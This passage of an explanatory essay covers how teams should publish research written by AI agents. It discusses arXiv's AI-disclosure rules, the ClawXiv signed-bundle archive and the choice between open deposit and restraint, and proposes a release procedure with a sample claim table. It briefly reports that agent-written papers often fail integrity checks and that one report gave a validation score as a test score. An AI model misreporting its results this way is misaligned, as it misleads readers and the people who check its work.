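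Other arXiv rules matter more to someone releasing agents' work. Authors must disclose significant use of AI and take responsibility for everything in the paper, and they can't list an AI tool as an author. According to CERN Courier (2026), they risk a year's suspension for submitting unchecked model output such as invented references, although research integrity experts doubt that arXiv can enforce this at scale. In computer science, review articles and position papers need peer review before they can go on arXiv. Report 200 consists mainly of other reports, so moderators could easily treat it as a review.

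*ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) describes a system that allows AI authors and packs a paper's text, sources and figures into a signed bundle. The bundle's identifier depends on its contents, so changing any file changes the identifier. The tools for making and publishing bundles already exist, but separate signatures for AI drafts and human edits are still planned, as is a large distributed archive.

ClawXiv checks whether a bundle is complete, compiles, has valid signatures and passes a narrow content-safety test. Kornai explicitly leaves scientific quality to authors and readers. A signed bundle would make it easy to prove that report 23 hadn't changed since its release, but the report's 84.2% would still be a validation score presented as a test score.

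### Open deposit or restraint

Avasthi (2026) argues for openness in a response to arXiv's limit. A negative result, a small change to a method or an abandoned analysis can help another laboratory long before a polished paper appears, and agents will produce many of these in legitimate work. Avasthi proposes that archives use software to check submissions and more quickly process those that link their claims to data, code and logs. Honest researchers produce these records anyway, and they are hard to fake convincingly.

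Attached files make checking possible, but they are weak evidence of quality when agents wrote the paper. All nine agents that Lee and colleagues tested had to supply code and logs, but 114 of the agents' 135 papers still failed on integrity. Archives would need software that compares the files with the text, but the best checker described so far certified less than a quarter of the numbers in its labelled tests.

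Another reason for openness is that outsiders who see only a team's successes face the same problem as the readers of report 17, who couldn't see the two runs in which no forgetting occurred. Researchers also need complete corpora to find out how errors accumulate in them.

The main reason to publish less is to save other people's time. Dietterich says that good papers can wait days or weeks because moderators are busy with bad ones. A team that publishes 200 unchecked reports leaves the checking to its readers. arXiv also complains about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several papers. An agent that writes a report after every experiment produces much the same kind of work.

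A team can meet most of both demands by publishing very few papers and depositing the rest of the corpus as a single data set. The deposit keeps the failures available for study without asking moderators to read 200 submissions or adding 200 titles to citation indexes. Storing the reports in one archive file is safer than putting them on separate web pages, because AI search tools readily repeat an obscure page when little else exists on its subject. Agents can still open the file, so every report in it needs its own label.

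### A release procedure

The team should start with claims that people outside it have tested with their own code and data. A favourable review of the text isn't enough. Suppose another laboratory trains six small models of its own, each with and without replay, and all six forget less with it. If replay made no difference, this would happen one time in 64. The team can then publish one paper, labelled as independently tested.

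| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Mixing in 10% of old examples reduces forgetting in the small models tested |
| Status | Confirmed outside the team |
| Outside evidence | Six models, with a link to the other laboratory's code and data |
| Team's own evidence | Run 412: 79.3% with replay. Runs 305 to 307: 78.6% on average without it, too close to decide |
| Artifacts | Code version, data hash, seeds, logs and results for all four runs |
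| Authorship | Names and versions of the models that ran the experiments and wrote the text; names of the people who checked it, and which parts they read |
| Internal citations | Report 23, for the method only; included in the deposit |
| Failed or unclear tests | With 5% old examples, accuracy was 75%, compared with 74% without any (one run each) |
| Corrections | Report 23 first gave 84.2%, which was a validation score |

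The authorship entry should list who did what, because "AI-assisted" could mean anything from spelling corrections to the whole study. Contaldi does this well, stating that a model gathered the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft under the author's direction. A named person must also take responsibility for the paper, since readers need someone to write to when they find a mistake.

Outside readers may not recognise an internal citation, so the team should mark each one. For evidence, the team should cite the run rather than the report that describes it. If it has to cite a report, it should include that report in the deposit and label it with its current status. Otherwise, readers will see a reference they can't open and may count it as independent support.

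The list of failed tests should cover every attempt to test the published claim, including those the team stopped early. Claims that nobody outside the team has confirmed, such as the Repetition Law, stay in the deposit, labeled as conjectures, and do not appear in the paper's abstract.

The correction record should be at the same address as the paper and give the date, the old value, the new value and the claims affected. The team should keep earlier versions available but mark them as replaced, and write to anyone it knows has cited a withdrawn claim. The team can't reach every copy, and an agent that retrieves only a few lines may not see the table, so the status and scope should also appear in the first sentence of the abstract and at the top of every deposited file.
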